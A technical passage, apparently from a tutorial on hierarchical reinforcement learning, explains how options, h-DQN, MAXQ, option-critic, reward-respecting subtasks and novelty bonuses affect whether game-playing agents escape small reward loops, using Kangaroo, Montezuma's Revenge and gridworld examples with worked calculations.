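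Because an option lasting k steps is discounted by γ^k, it has the same value as its actions taken one at a time. Suppose the route to the earlier goal, 300 steps away, consists of five 60-step options. At γ = 0.99, each option multiplies the value of what follows by 0.99⁶⁰, or about 0.55. All five together multiply it by 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 0.05, just as 300 separate steps would. A repeatable goal that gives 100 points is still worth 5.2, and the loop is still worth 9.5, so an agent with accurate value estimates will choose the loop with or without options.

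Sutton and colleagues state that adding options to the single actions leaves the best achievable values unchanged. The outcome can change, however, if the designer removes choices. An agent that can choose only among climbing options can't punch monkeys all day. Ye and colleagues restrict their agents less severely, with logical rules for choosing an option. But a restricted agent may also lose access to the best policy, so the designer has to know which behaviour to rule out.

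### How options make a long route easier to find and learn

If options don't change which policy is best, any benefit has to come from learning. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a drone whose controller acts every 0.03 seconds. A 30-second flight takes 1,000 decisions, but a high-level controller that picked a new skill every three seconds would make only ten.

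A route is easier to find by chance when it takes fewer decisions. Suppose an agent has six reliable options and has to choose five particular ones in order. If it chooses at random and a wrong choice ends the attempt, it succeeds on average once in 6⁵, or 7,776, attempts. The earlier calculation for a sequence of 20 joystick actions gave about 10²⁵ attempts.

This advantage can be lost if the options are unreliable or if the high-level controller learns to prefer the near reward. If each option succeeds only half the time, an agent that makes all five correct choices still completes the route only 3% of the time. If the controller already prefers a fighting option and explores with ε = 0.1, it picks any particular other option once in 60 choices, so making five correct choices in a row takes about 778 million attempts on average. Options therefore help most if the controller explores widely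 before it settles on the near reward.

With options, credit also reaches the opening choice after fewer successes. On the earlier eight-step route, Q-learning first changed the value of the opening move on the eighth success, by about 0.0005 points. If the route consists of two four-step options, the value of the opening option first changes on the second success, by about 0.63 points.

Sutton and colleagues demonstrated both effects in a grid of four rooms joined by hallways, where each move went in the wrong direction a third of the time. They gave the agent eight ready-made options, two per room, each leading to one of the room's hallways. When they calculated values backwards from a goal in a hallway, two rounds with the options gave accurate values for every cell. With single moves, two rounds covered only the cells within two steps of the goal. A learning agent with options also reached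 the goal much sooner, even in its first episode.

The hallways had been useful subgoals partly because one of them was the goal, and moving the goal to the middle of a room shrank the advantage. No hallway option stops there, so an agent with only those options had to come across the goal by chance while walking between hallways, and in the long run it did worse than an ordinary agent. An agent that could also make single moves did not have this problem.

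Sutton and colleagues also describe how an agent can learn an option's policy instead of being given one. The designer assigns a value to each state where the option could end, such as 1 for the intended hallway and 0 for any other exit, and the agent learns to end the option in a valuable state. They assume someone has already chosen the subgoals.

### How h-DQN works

Kulkarni, Narasimhan and colleagues (2016), in *Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning*, combined these ideas with deep Q-networks. Their agent, h-DQN, has a meta-controller that chooses subgoals and a controller that chooses actions. A third component, the internal critic, checks whether the agent has reached the current subgoal. Training proceeds as follows:

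1. The meta-controller receives the state s and picks a subgoal g from a fixed set, using ε-greedy exploration.
2. The controller receives both the state and the subgoal and picks an action.
3. The game returns a new state and any points, f. The critic gives the controller an intrinsic reward, r, of 1 if the agent has reached the subgoal and 0 otherwise.
4. The agent stores this step in the controller's replay memory and adds the points to a running total, F. It then updates both networks on random samples from their own memories.
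5. The controller keeps acting until the agent reaches the subgoal or the episode ends. The agent then stores the starting state, the subgoal, the total F and the final state in the meta-controller's replay memory, and the meta-controller chooses again.

The two networks learn different values:

$$Q_1^*(s,a;g) = \mathbb{E}\Big[r + \gamma\max_{a'}Q_1^*(s',a';g)\Big]$$

$$Q_2^*(s,g) = \mathbb{E}\Big[F + \gamma\max_{g'}Q_2^*(s_{t+N},g')\Big]$$

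Here N is the number of steps the controller spends on the subgoal. The two memories are separate because the controller records an experience at every step, while the meta-controller records one only when a subgoal ends. In the Atari experiment, the controller's memory held a million experiences and the meta-controller's held 50,000.

The controller's reward doesn't include the game's points. In Kangaroo, a controller with the subgoal of reaching a ladder would earn nothing for punching a monkey on the way, so those points couldn't divert it. The meta-controller still learns from the score, and the agent depends on the meta-controller to choose the ladder as a subgoal.

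The controller is a single network shared by all subgoals, so what it learns about reaching one ladder can help it reach another. Each subgoal has its own exploration rate, which falls to 0.1 once the agent reaches that subgoal more than 90% of the time. Harder subgoals continue to get more exploration.

### The effect of discounting once per subgoal

The equation for Q₂ multiplies the value of the next subgoal by γ, where the options equation would use γ^N. Kulkarni and colleagues state that discounting runs over sequences of goals, not individual actions. With this change to the training objective, the reward at the end of the 300-step route keeps 0.99⁵, or about 95%, of its value if the route takes five subgoals, compared with 5% under ordinary discounting.

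The table applies both rules to the earlier example, with γ = 0.99. The agent earns 1 point every 10 steps in the loop, and each round of the loop counts as one high-level choice.

| | Discount at every step | Discount once per choice |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the loop | 9.5 | 99 |
| Value of a repeatable 100-point goal | 5.2 | 1,940 |
| A repeatable goal must pay more than | 183 | 5.1 |
| A one-time goal must pay more than | 193 | 104 |

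Discounting once per choice makes the agent far more willing to pursue the goal, but it can make the agent too willing. The agent now prefers a repeatable goal worth 10 points to the loop, even though the loop earns 30 points in the same 300 steps. The rule ignores how long each choice takes, so it favours slow options over quick ones. If the punching option instead lasted 60 steps and earned 6 points, every choice would take the same time. A repeatable goal would then have to be worth about 31 points for the agent to prefer it, close to the 30 it needs to beat the loop on long-run score.

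Comparing h-DQN with an ordinary DQN that has the same γ therefore doesn't isolate the effect of hierarchy, because the two agents also look different distances ahead. To give a reward 300 steps away the same weight as h-DQN does, the ordinary DQN would need a γ of about 0.9998, which would make its values much harder to learn.

### The six-state example

Kulkarni and colleagues first tested a simple version of their agent, without neural networks, on a line of six states. The agent starts in state 2. Moving left always works. Trying to move right works half the time and otherwise moves the agent left. The episode ends when the agent reaches state 1, where it earns 1 point if it has visited state 6 during the episode and 0.01 if it hasn't.

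Going straight to the exit earns 0.01. An agent that always tries to move right is equally likely to move either way, so it reaches state 6 before state 1 with probability 1/5. Its expected reward without discounting is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.208. Even with γ = 0.99, trying to reach state 6 is worth about 0.18, so discounting does not justify taking the quick exit.

Ordinary Q-learning learned to take the quick exit and earned 0.01. The hierarchical agent, which could pick any state as a subgoal, learned to pick states 4, 5 and 6 and averaged about 0.13 over ten runs. Exploration probably explains part of the shortfall from 0.208, since an agent that heads right but takes a random action 10% of the time earns about 0.17.

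Kulkarni and colleagues present the task as a demonstration of goal-driven exploration, but it is also hard because the reward depends on whether the agent has visited state 6, which the current state doesn't record. The agent always enters state 1 from state 2, so in ordinary one-step Q-learning it receives a reward only on that move. States 3 to 6 then get discounted copies of state 2's value. The table stores the same value for state 2 before and after a visit to state 6, although state 2 is worth more afterward. A Q-learning agent would therefore still prefer the exit after visiting state 6 many times, and even an agent that moves at random gets there about once in 121 episodes.

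The meta-controller avoids this problem because it learns from longer stretches of experience. Once the agent reaches state 6, the meta-controller chooses the next subgoal. If it picks state 1, the agent always earns 1 point on arrival, so state 6 gets a high value. A flat agent could learn the same thing if it credited each action with the reward at the end of the episode, or if its state recorded whether it had visited state 6. The experiment shows that learning over longer stretches can help, but not that this requires a hierarchy.

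### Subgoals in Montezuma's Revenge

The Atari test used the first room of Montezuma's Revenge, where the agent earns no points until it reaches the key, which is worth 100. Opening a door earns another 300. DQN scored 0, and the best earlier system that Kulkarni and colleagues cite averaged 4.16.

Kulkarni and colleagues built a custom object detector to supply the subgoals. They report results for six: the key, the top-left and top-right doors, the middle ladder, and the two bottom ladders. The critic counted a subgoal as complete when the player's character reached the object. The agent still had to learn how to reach each object and which ones to choose, but it didn't have to discover that ladders, doors and keys matter.

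For about the first 2.3 million steps of training, the meta-controller chose subgoals at random while the controller learned to reach them. Both then trained together for about 2 million more steps. The agent learned easy subgoals first, such as the middle ladder, and later the key and the bottom ladders. By the end it earned around 400 points per episode, the combined value of the key and one door.

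The first phase explains much of how h-DQN avoids settling too early. The controller practises reaching every subgoal before the meta-controller commits to any of them, so the agent has learned some of the skills it needs for the distant goal before the score can influence which subgoal it chooses. However, Montezuma's Revenge has no easy points near the start to compete with the key. The result shows that subgoals can get an agent through a long stretch without reward, but in Kangaroo easy points also compete with the distant goal.

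Kulkarni and colleagues list several things their agent would need to complete the whole game, including automatic discovery of objects, a short-term memory and a way to interrupt an option. Sutton and colleagues had already described a rule for interruption, in which the agent drops an option as soon as switching has a higher estimated value than continuing. In Kangaroo, this rule could let the agent abandon its walk to the ladder to avoid an incoming coconut.

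### Getting past a nearby reward

*Learning Representations in Model-Free Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Rafati and Noelle, 2018) tested a similar agent on a task that does have a smaller reward along the way. The agent moves around four rooms, earning 10 points for reaching a key and 40 for then reaching a lock. It loses 2 points whenever it bumps into a wall.

Rafati and Noelle gave the flat agent a comparable network and the same training settings as the hierarchical agent. The flat agent learned to reach the key and then stayed around it, even though it acted at random 20% of the time. The hierarchical agent completed the task in more than 90% of episodes early in training, and in all of them after about 40,000 episodes.

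This task has the same complication as the six-state example, because the state doesn't record whether the agent is carrying the key. The flat agent therefore has to treat a square near the key the same way before and after picking up the key. The hierarchical agent can choose the lock as its next subgoal once it reaches the key, so its current subgoal acts as a kind of memory. In a fairer test of hierarchy, the state would record whether the agent has the key for both agents.

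Rafati and Noelle also let the agent find its own subgoals from recent experience. One method picks out unusual events, such as a rare large reward or a sudden change of screen. The other groups similar experiences into clusters and uses the centre of each cluster as a subgoal. In the four-room task, the clusters roughly match the rooms. In the first room of Montezuma's Revenge, their agent found the key, doors, ladders and rope, and learned to earn 400 points. An edge detector helped by supplying the locations the agent practised reaching at the start.

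### Does hierarchy deserve the credit?

Unlike a flat agent, agents such as h-DQN have a high-level controller, extra rewards for subgoals, longer steps to learn from and often some knowledge from the designer. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), a survey of hierarchical reinforcement learning, groups the proposed benefits for learning into better exploration, better credit assignment and easier transfer to new tasks. To test whether an agent needs a hierarchy to get these benefits, some researchers have removed one part at a time.

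Dilokthanakul, Pawlowski and colleagues (2017), in *Feature Control as Intrinsic Motivation for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, found evidence against their own explanation. In one version of their agent, the meta-controller picks one of 36 patches of the screen every 100 steps, and the lower-level controller earns an intrinsic reward for changing the pixels there. In the other, the meta-controller picks a feature, a pattern that the agent's neural network has learned to detect, and the controller earns a reward for changing how strongly the network responds to it. The controller also receives part of the game's reward:

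$$r = \beta\, r_{\text{extrinsic}} + (1-\beta)\, r_{\text{intrinsic}}$$

Here β is a weight, unrelated to an option's termination rule. A weight of 0.75 worked best in all four games used to compare weights. With β = 0, the agent performed very poorly because it could only follow the limited set of subgoals. With β = 1, it kept its hierarchy but received no intrinsic reward, and did about as well as an ordinary flat agent. In Montezuma's Revenge, the feature version with β = 0.75 matched an earlier hierarchical agent's best score with less than a fifth as much experience.

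In November 2017, Dilokthanakul and colleagues updated their paper to report that a flat agent trained on the same mixture of rewards performed as well as their hierarchical agent in Montezuma's Revenge. They concluded that the meta-controller's decisions "do not significantly contribute" to the agent's success, and that the benefit came more from the useful features the network learned through the intrinsic reward. The new comparison covers only one game, but they had used that game to highlight the advantage of their method.

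*Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?* (Nachum, Tang and colleagues, 2019) tested the question more systematically, using four tasks in which a simulated four-legged robot has to walk through a maze or push a block. Hierarchical agents did well, while flat agents made almost no progress in 10 million steps. The high-level controller made a new choice every ten steps. It also discounted once per choice, but this did not favour slow choices because every choice lasted equally long.

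Researchers trained a flat agent alongside a hierarchical one to separate hierarchy's effect on learning from its effect on exploration. The flat agent drew 30% of its training data from the hierarchical agent's experience and the rest from its own. It also used multi-step rewards, so each update added up the rewards from several steps before using a value estimate. With three-step rewards, it roughly matched the hierarchical agent on three tasks and did slightly worse on the fourth. Multi-step rewards had not helped a flat agent make progress without the hierarchical agent's experience. The hierarchy's main contribution was therefore the experience it collected.

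Nachum and colleagues then looked for simpler ways to collect such experience. In one method, two flat policies take turns controlling the robot for several steps at a time. One policy learns from the task's reward, and the other learns to reach randomly chosen locations. In the other method, five policies take turns, and all of them learn from the task's reward. This resembles the bootstrapped DQN of Osband and colleagues, which follows one value estimate for a whole episode. Each method matched the hierarchical agents on three of the four tasks, but each fell short on a different task.

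These results suggest that persistent exploration matters more than a learned high-level controller, but they don't show that a single ordinary policy is enough. The method with random locations still uses a separate policy with its own reward for reaching subgoals. When Nachum and colleagues merged the separate networks into one, performance fell. Their hierarchical agents that chose locations as subgoals received those locations as coordinates, which suits walking robots better than Atari games. Nachum and colleagues note that other designs, sparser rewards or tasks that require transfer might give different results.

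Large-scale training also gives reason to doubt that hierarchy is necessary. The Gradient's 2019 article *The Promise of Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* quotes OpenAI researchers who had expected long tasks to require new methods such as hierarchy. Their results suggested that existing algorithms could handle these tasks if run at sufficient scale and with reasonable exploration.

Hierarchy plays a larger role in more recent large-scale experiments. *Scalable Option Learning in High-Throughput Environments* (2025) compares agents on tasks where credit assignment is difficult, including the dungeon game NetHack. Flat agents struggled to escape poor policies even with intrinsic rewards. A hierarchical agent that learned only from the task's reward did no better than the flat agents. The best agent combined hierarchy with useful rewards for each option, and the paper concludes that some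 hard problems need both.

This partly agrees with the 2017 experiments, where a hierarchy without intrinsic reward also brought no gain. The results differ on whether a flat agent can use the intrinsic rewards as well as a hierarchical one can. This may depend on whether those rewards are helpful everywhere. *Scalable Option Learning in High-Throughput Environments* describes useful option rewards as ones that match the best policy in certain parts of the task. In Kangaroo, a reward for climbing is useful at a ladder, while a reward for fighting is useful only when a monkey blocks the way. A flat agent that receives the sum of both could keep fighting when it should climb, whereas a high-level controller can switch between the two rewards.

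## How a hierarchy can make the problem worse

A hierarchy adds parts that can go wrong. The controller may choose options badly, and an option may have a poorly designed reward or ending rule.

### The controller can learn the old preference

Suppose a controller chooses between a punching option, which lasts 10 steps and gives 1 point, and a climbing option, which lasts 60 steps and gives nothing. Five climbs in a row reach a goal worth 1,000 points, and then the level restarts. At γ = 0.99, climbing repeatedly is worth about 52 and punching forever is worth 9.5, so the best controller climbs.

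A controller that has earned points only by punching has no estimate of what the goal is worth. Its estimate for a climb is just the value of punching discounted over a 60-step delay, 0.55 × 9.5, or 5.2. The estimate for punching right away is almost twice as high, so the controller learns to prefer punching. Random exploration rarely corrects this, because the controller would have to choose five climbs in a row by chance to reach the goal.

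Emunds, Blüml and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Meta-Policies for Neural Decision Making*, compared hierarchies with and without separate rewards for each skill. In one baseline, the controller and all the skills learned from the game's score. Like the flat agents, this baseline tended to focus on whatever earned the most points, which was shooting in Seaquest and handling threats in Kangaroo.

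Their own agent, NEXUS, gives each skill its own reward, such as one for moving up. All the skills learn from all the agent's experience, so climbing can improve even while the controller is choosing to fight. One version of NEXUS has a neural controller that still learns only from the score, but it acquired the skills more evenly and got further in Kangaroo than the baselines. So training the controller on the score doesn't always bring back the preference for small, frequent rewards. A controller with a reliable climbing skill is more likely to learn what climbing leads to. However, another neural high-level controller failed in Kangaroo, so the result may depend on the design.

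A designer can also restrict the controller with rules. In the strictest version of NEXUS for Seaquest, the submarine must surface when oxygen is low or all the divers are aboard, even if another action would score more. In a looser version, the rules list the permitted skills and a learned controller chooses among them. Its Seaquest rules always permit fighting, so the agent could still get stuck in a shooting loop.

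### Writing a reward for each level

Instead of restricting the controller's choices, a designer can reward them. Qian, Diaz and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language*, add one reward at each level:

- The high-level reward depends on the current state, the option that has just ended and the option the controller chooses next. It can favour a particular order of subtasks.
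- The low-level reward depends on the state, the current option and the action. It can favour a particular way of carrying out a subtask, such as keeping away from a hazard while carrying supplies.

The controller still receives the task's reward, and each option still receives a reward for completing its subtask. The new rewards come on top.

Their method, L2HR, uses the language model GPT-4o to turn written instructions into reward code. It first discards code that doesn't run. It then trains options with the remaining low-level rewards and drops those that complete too few subtasks. Finally, it trains controllers with the high-level rewards and drops those that earn too little task reward. For comparison, Qian and colleagues had the same model write a flat reward, which depends only on the state and the action, and used it at both levels. They generated 24 candidate rewards for each method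 in each environment.

The table shows how many of the resulting agents followed the high-level instruction perfectly, among those that completed the task.

| Environment | High-level instruction | Flat reward | Separate rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescue World | Deliver all supplies of one type before switching | 12.50% | 76.92% |
| iTHOR, a simulated household | Deliver a different item from the last one | 0% | 87.50% |
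| Kitchen | Chop the vegetables in a given order | 10.00% | 92.86% |

In Rescue World and iTHOR, the flat reward could not express the instruction because the state didn't record the previous delivery. Adding it to the state would remove this obstacle. In Kitchen, a flat reward could express the chopping order, but its code had to determine from coordinates which vegetable the agent was chopping, and only one candidate did so.

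The Kitchen percentages exclude candidates that failed the task, and correspond to 1 of 10 agents with a flat reward and 13 of 14 with a hierarchical one. Counting all 24 candidates gives 1 against 13, so the difference remains large. Fifteen people who watched videos of the Kitchen agents rated how well they followed the instruction at 1.70 out of 5 for flat rewards and 4.47 for hierarchical ones. The low-level policies in Kitchen were fixed, so this environment tests only the high-level reward.

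Badly written rewards can also do harm. In iTHOR, the agent was supposed to keep away from a stool while fetching or delivering eggs. Agents with flat rewards were worse at avoiding it than agents with no added reward, because the generated code penalised being near the stool only at the moment of picking up or putting down an egg.

These instructions concern how an agent does a task it can already complete, and none of the environments has a reward loop the agent could exploit. In Kangaroo, a designer could reward the controller for choosing the next ladder, but a bonus for every ladder could lead it to climb up and down repeatedly. L2HR's final check might not detect this because it is based on the task's reward, and an agent can score well in Kangaroo without rescuing the joey.

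### When the nearest exit is the wrong one

Even a controller that chooses sensibly can do badly if its options pursue their own rewards too narrowly. Dietterich (2000), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition*, describes a method, MAXQ, that divides a task into subtasks, which can themselves contain smaller subtasks. The paper distinguishes two standards for the result:

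- A policy is **hierarchically optimal** if it earns the most reward of any policy that the hierarchy allows.
- A policy is **recursively optimal** if each subtask's policy is the best one for that subtask's own reward, given the policies of the subtasks below it.

A hierarchically optimal policy can be worse than the best flat policy because the hierarchy may exclude some behaviour, and a recursively optimal policy can be even worse.

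In Dietterich's example, a robot has to get from the left room of a small maze to a goal in the right room. Two doors connect the rooms, and the robot loses 1 point for each move. One subtask is to leave the left room, and the other is to reach the goal. The upper door is two moves from the goal, and the lower door is six.

Suppose the robot is two moves from the lower exit and four from the upper one. The exit subtask treats both exits as equally good, so its best policy takes the lower one. The whole journey then takes 2 + 6 = 8 moves, while the upper exit would take 4 + 2 = 6. Each subtask follows its own shortest route, and the controller can't correct the result because its only way to leave the room is to call the exit subtask.

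The designer can fix this with a pseudo-reward, an extra reward that a subtask receives during learning for ending in a particular state. If the upper exit gives −2 and the lower exit −6, the totals are −6 and −8, so the exit subtask learns to take the upper door. With the right pseudo-rewards, and all the basic actions available within the subtask, the recursively optimal policy is also hierarchically optimal. But the right pseudo-rewards are the values of the exits in the full task, which the designer usually doesn't know. Dietterich describes an earlier algorithm that starts with guesses and corrects them by solving the hierarchy repeatedly, but this isn't always faster than solving the original task without a hierarchy.

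MAXQ uses the weaker standard because it lets the agent learn a subtask once and reuse it anywhere. *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization of Expensive Cost Functions* (2010) describes a compromise in which the designer gives a subtask extra information where the context matters. For example, if an exit subtask included the destination as an input, the agent could learn a different exit for each destination.

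The problem doesn't arise in every task. Andersen, Vrancx and Bou-Ammar (2018) note in *Learning High-level Representations from Demonstrations* that if a task gives rewards only at subgoals, reaching each subgoal as quickly as possible leads to the best overall behaviour. Their subgoals are specific places or events, such as picking up a key, so there is no choice between exits. If the task also has rewards or penalties along the way, the quickest route to a subgoal may be a bad one.

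### Keeping the task's reward inside each option

Sutton, Machado and colleagues (2022), in *Reward-Respecting Subtasks for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, propose options that take those rewards into account. A reward-respecting option maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j=1}^{K}\gamma^{j-1}R_j + \gamma^{K-1}z(S_K)\right]$$

where R is the task's own reward and K is the step at which the option stops. The stopping value, z, is the estimated value of the final state in the main task plus a bonus for reaching the subgoal. Without the bonus, the option would simply try to solve the main task.

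One experiment used a grid of two rooms joined by a hallway. The goal gives 1 point, and the direct route from the start to the hallway crosses a field where the agent loses 1 point per step. An option that takes the shortest path to the hallway goes through the field, while a reward-respecting option goes around it. The researchers gave the agent accurate models of the options and measured how quickly it could plan a route. Adding the reward-respecting option made planning much faster than using single actions alone, while adding the shortest-path option made it slower.

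The option's route depends on the size of the stopping value. Suppose the short route takes 8 steps and loses a point on each of its third, fourth and fifth steps, while the safe route takes 12 steps. At γ = 0.99, the penalties total about 2.9 points after discounting, and arriving four steps earlier gains about 3.7% of the stopping value. The option therefore takes the safe route unless the stopping value is above about 79. Sutton and colleagues saw the same effect in their grid. The option avoided the field when the stopping value at the hallway was 1, but at 100 it went straight through, much like an ordinary shortest-path option.

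Planning was again fastest with reward-respecting options in a larger grid with four rooms, where a third of moves went in the wrong direction. Planning with only single actions eventually reached a slightly higher estimated value than planning with any set of options, though the difference may not be meaningful. All these tests used small grids, and their rewards matched the intended task.

Because it keeps the task's reward, a reward-respecting option also inherits any fault in that reward. Suppose a kangaroo is 60 steps from a ladder and can earn 1 point every 10 steps by punching. At γ = 0.99, a reward-respecting option will stay and punch instead of heading for the ladder unless the stopping value is above about 17. The h-DQN controller avoids this problem because it ignores the game's points, but it would also ignore a penalty field. Keeping the task's reward inside an option therefore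 helps when that reward penalizes things the agent should avoid, but can hurt when it is what keeps the agent in a loop.

### Why learned options collapse

Designers can also avoid choosing subgoals by letting an agent learn its own options. *The Option-Critic Architecture* (Bacon, Harb and Precup, 2016) introduced a method that learns the options' policies, their termination rules and the controller together from the task's reward. The designer only has to choose the number of options.

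Andersen and colleagues describe two ways such methods tend to fail. One option may learn to do the whole task, or the agent may switch options at every step. In both cases, the hierarchy no longer divides the task into useful parts.

The option-critic objective allows both outcomes because it includes only the task return. An agent can achieve the best return with one option that covers the whole task, or with options that each last a single action, so it gains nothing from using more options or making them last longer.

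The learning rule even favours short options. It adjusts the chance of ending option o in state s according to the option's advantage:

$$A(s,o) = Q(s,o) - V(s)$$

Here Q is the value of continuing with the option, and V is the expected value of letting the controller choose again. Training makes the option last longer when the advantage, Q − V, is positive and end sooner when it is negative. But if the controller always picks the option with the highest value, V equals that highest value, so the advantage is never above zero. Training then never pushes an option to last longer, and it makes the current option more likely to end whenever another looks slightly better.

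Bacon and colleagues noticed this shrinking and added 0.01 to the advantage to counter it. Their agent outscored the original DQN in Seaquest. When they gave it only two options in that game, one specialised in moving up and the other in moving down. Learned options can therefore last for a while and still have little to do with subgoals such as rescuing divers.

*When Waiting is not an Option* (Harb, Bacon and colleagues, 2017) turned this correction into a deliberation cost, η, a penalty subtracted from the agent's reward whenever an option ends. An option then tends to continue unless switching is better by more than η. With η = 0.02 and γ = 0.99, the penalty is 0.02 per step for an option that ends after every step, and about 0.002 for one with a 90% chance of continuing at each step.

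Without the cost, the chance of ending an option quickly rose to 100% in their Atari experiments. With it, options lasted longer, and in the maze game Amidar they ended mainly at intersections, where the agent had to choose a direction. The effect on scores was uneven:

| Deliberation cost | Amidar | Asterix | Breakout | Hero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 512 | 1,950 | 395 | 2,625 |
| 0.02, immediate cost only | 880 | 5,400 | 430 | 20,100 |
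| 0.03, immediate cost only | 854 | 3,000 | 363 | 13,490 |
| 0.005, including future costs | 323 | 3,200 | 407 | 0 |
| 0.025, including future costs | 777 | 8,700 | 414 | 13,630 |

This is difficult partly because the cost has to suit the size of the game's rewards. A cost that lengthens options in one game may have little effect in another where values are much higher.

Longer options aren't necessarily better, as Ammoura, Kayal and Daher (2026), in *Opportunity-Cost Option-Critic*, found in a grid of four rooms. They compared several costs, including one that shrinks the longer an option lasts. Their own method bases the cost on how much better the current option is than the best alternative, so the cost falls to zero when another option is at least as good. Every method reached the goal in every test episode, but the routes differed in length:

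| Method | Average steps per option | Average steps to the goal |
|---|---|---|
| No deliberation cost | 1.5 | 26.6 |
| Fixed cost of 0.01 | 2.3 | 30.2 |
| Cost based on duration | 27.3 | 68.7 |
| Cost based on value | 3.0 | 19.1 |

The duration-based cost produced by far the longest options and the longest routes. The value-based cost also helped when Ammoura and colleagues moved the goal in a pinball task. Agents using it succeeded in 52% of the first ten episodes after the change, compared with 18% for a fixed cost and 15% for the duration-based cost, though results varied widely between the ten runs.

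Deliberation costs do little to stop one option from taking over the whole task. An option that never ends never incurs the cost, so a high cost can encourage this collapse. Reward-respecting subtasks address the problem more directly by giving each option a different stopping bonus, and so a different objective. Sutton and colleagues found that option-critic rarely learned four distinct, useful options in their four-room grid, and that some of its options looked random in most of the grid. They attribute this partly to the lack of separate stopping values. Option-critic also learns only about states that its options usually visit, and a deliberation cost would not change that.

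### When an option passes its test without making progress

A hand-designed option can fail in another way. The designer has to write a test for whether the option has succeeded, and the agent may find an easier way to pass it than doing what the designer intended.

Dietterich reports that this mistake was easy to make in experiments with MAXQ, and illustrates it with the two-room maze. Suppose the robot can now also move west, back into the left room. The designer defines the subtask for the right room like the one for the left room, so the subtask succeeds when the robot either reaches the goal or leaves the room.

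A robot that has just come through the lower door is six moves from the goal but only one move from the door. It loses 1 point by leaving and 6 by reaching the goal, so the subtask's best policy is to go back. The exit subtask then sends the robot into the right room again, and it moves between the rooms forever, even though both subtasks succeed every time. The controller can't break the loop because, except in a few positions close to the goal, the only option it can use in the right room is the one that leaves.

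To fix this, the subtask can still end when the robot leaves the room, but only reaching the goal should count as success. Dietterich gave other endings a fixed pseudo-reward such as −100, which makes leaving a 101-point loss in this example. This worked well on the problems in the paper, but Dietterich warns that such bugs can be hard to avoid in more complex tasks.

A stopping value based on the main task would also remove this loop. If the robot steps out of the room, it still has to step back in and make six more moves, so it loses 8 points in total instead of 6. With accurate value estimates, the option would move the robot toward the goal without a special penalty.

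A similar problem could arise in Kangaroo if an option succeeds whenever the kangaroo touches a ladder. She could touch it, step away and touch it again without climbing. Andersen and colleagues prevent the simplest form of this by not letting an agent start an option whose subgoal it has already reached, but stepping away makes the option available again. It would be safer to count the option as successful only if she reaches a higher floor than the one where it began.

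## Novelty bonuses: what they fix and what they break

Subgoals help only if somebody knows which places or events matter. A designer who doesn't know can reward the agent for reaching anything new. The usual form adds a bonus, i_t, to the task's reward, e_t:

$$r_t = e_t + \beta\, i_t$$

The weight β sets how much novelty counts relative to the task's own reward. The novelty bonus shrinks as a place becomes familiar, so the agent should explore early in training and focus on the task's reward later.

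### How a fading bonus outbids a reward loop

Suppose an agent can punch for 1 point every 10 steps, as in the earlier example. It can also climb a 300-step route that leads to a new place every 10 steps but earns no points before the top. Each place gives a bonus of 1/√n on the agent's nth visit. With β = 5, the first climb earns 5 per 10 steps, five times as much as punching. By the twenty-second climb, each place gives about 1.07. Punching gives 1.05 if the agent has already seen that scene 10,000 times, so from the next climb on, the agent prefers to punch. (This compares what each choice earns at the time and ignores later changes in the bonus.)

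The weight β strongly affects how long the agent keeps climbing. With β = 10 it climbs 82 times, and with β = 1 it never starts.

If there is a large reward at the top, 22 climbs may be enough for the agent to learn its value. But once the bonus has faded, the agent chooses by the task's reward alone, with the same discounting and clipping as before. At γ = 0.99, it keeps climbing only if a repeatable goal gives more than 183 points. A novelty bonus can therefore help an agent that has failed to find the better policy. If the reward or training setup favours the loop, the bonus may hide the problem for a while but can't correct it.

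The bonus also has to fade slowly enough. If it shrank as 1/n instead of 1/√n, the agent in the example would climb only four times. Bellemare and colleagues (2016) cite a proof by Kolter and Ng that no bonus shrinking as fast as 1/n can guarantee efficient learning of a near-optimal policy. Bonuses that shrink as 1/√n have such guarantees in tasks small enough for the agent to count its visits.

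### Counting screens that rarely repeat

Counting visits doesn't work directly in Atari games, because the same screen rarely appears twice and almost every count would be zero. Bellemare and colleagues replaced the count with a pseudo-count. They used a density model, which learns from the screens so far how probable each screen is. Let ρ be the probability the model gives a screen before the agent sees it, and ρ′ the probability after the model has learned from that one sighting. If the model were counting N̂ sightings among n̂ screens, these would be

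$$\rho = \frac{\hat N}{\hat n}, \qquad \rho' = \frac{\hat N + 1}{\hat n + 1}$$

and solving the two equations gives

$$\hat N = \frac{\rho\,(1-\rho')}{\rho'-\rho}$$

If one sighting of a screen raises its probability from 2% to 2.97%, the pseudo-count is 2, while a rise to 10% gives a pseudo-count of only about 0.2 because the sighting changed the model much more. The model gives similar screens similar probabilities, so a familiar room with an enemy in a slightly different place still counts as familiar.

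Bellemare and colleagues checked the method in Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a busy road. The pseudo-count for reaching the far side was almost zero the first time. It then grew roughly in proportion to the real number of crossings but stayed well below it. The chicken had crossed 1,285 times by the end.

The bonus in their Atari experiments was

$$\frac{0.05}{\sqrt{\hat N + 0.01}}$$

A completely new screen gives a bonus of 0.5, and a screen with a pseudo-count of 1 gives about 0.05. One new screen therefore gives less than a clipped reward of 1, but three in a row give more. In Montezuma's Revenge, where most published agents scored close to zero, a DQN-based agent with this bonus learned to travel through 15 of the first level's 24 rooms within 50 million frames. One run consistently scored 6,600 points by 100 million frames. The agent also learned partly from the full return of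 each episode, which helped both with and without the bonus.

The gains were smaller across a wider set of games. Bellemare and colleagues added the bonus to A3C, an algorithm closely related to A2C, and trained it on 60 games. A3C failed to score at least 50% better than random play in 15 games without the bonus and in 10 with it.

### Rewarding prediction errors

A prediction network can also measure novelty, since it usually makes larger errors on things it has seldom seen. In 2017, Pathak and colleagues used this idea in an agent that predicts the result of each action and earns a bonus for its errors. If f turns a screen into a list of features and f̂ is the prediction, the bonus has the form

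$$i_t = \big\|\hat f(x_t, a_t) - f(x_{t+1})\big\|^2$$

where x_t is the current screen and a_t the action. As the agent repeats an experience, the prediction improves and the bonus falls. But if the outcome is random, the prediction never becomes accurate and the bonus never disappears. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem, after a thought experiment in which an agent sits forever in front of a television showing static.

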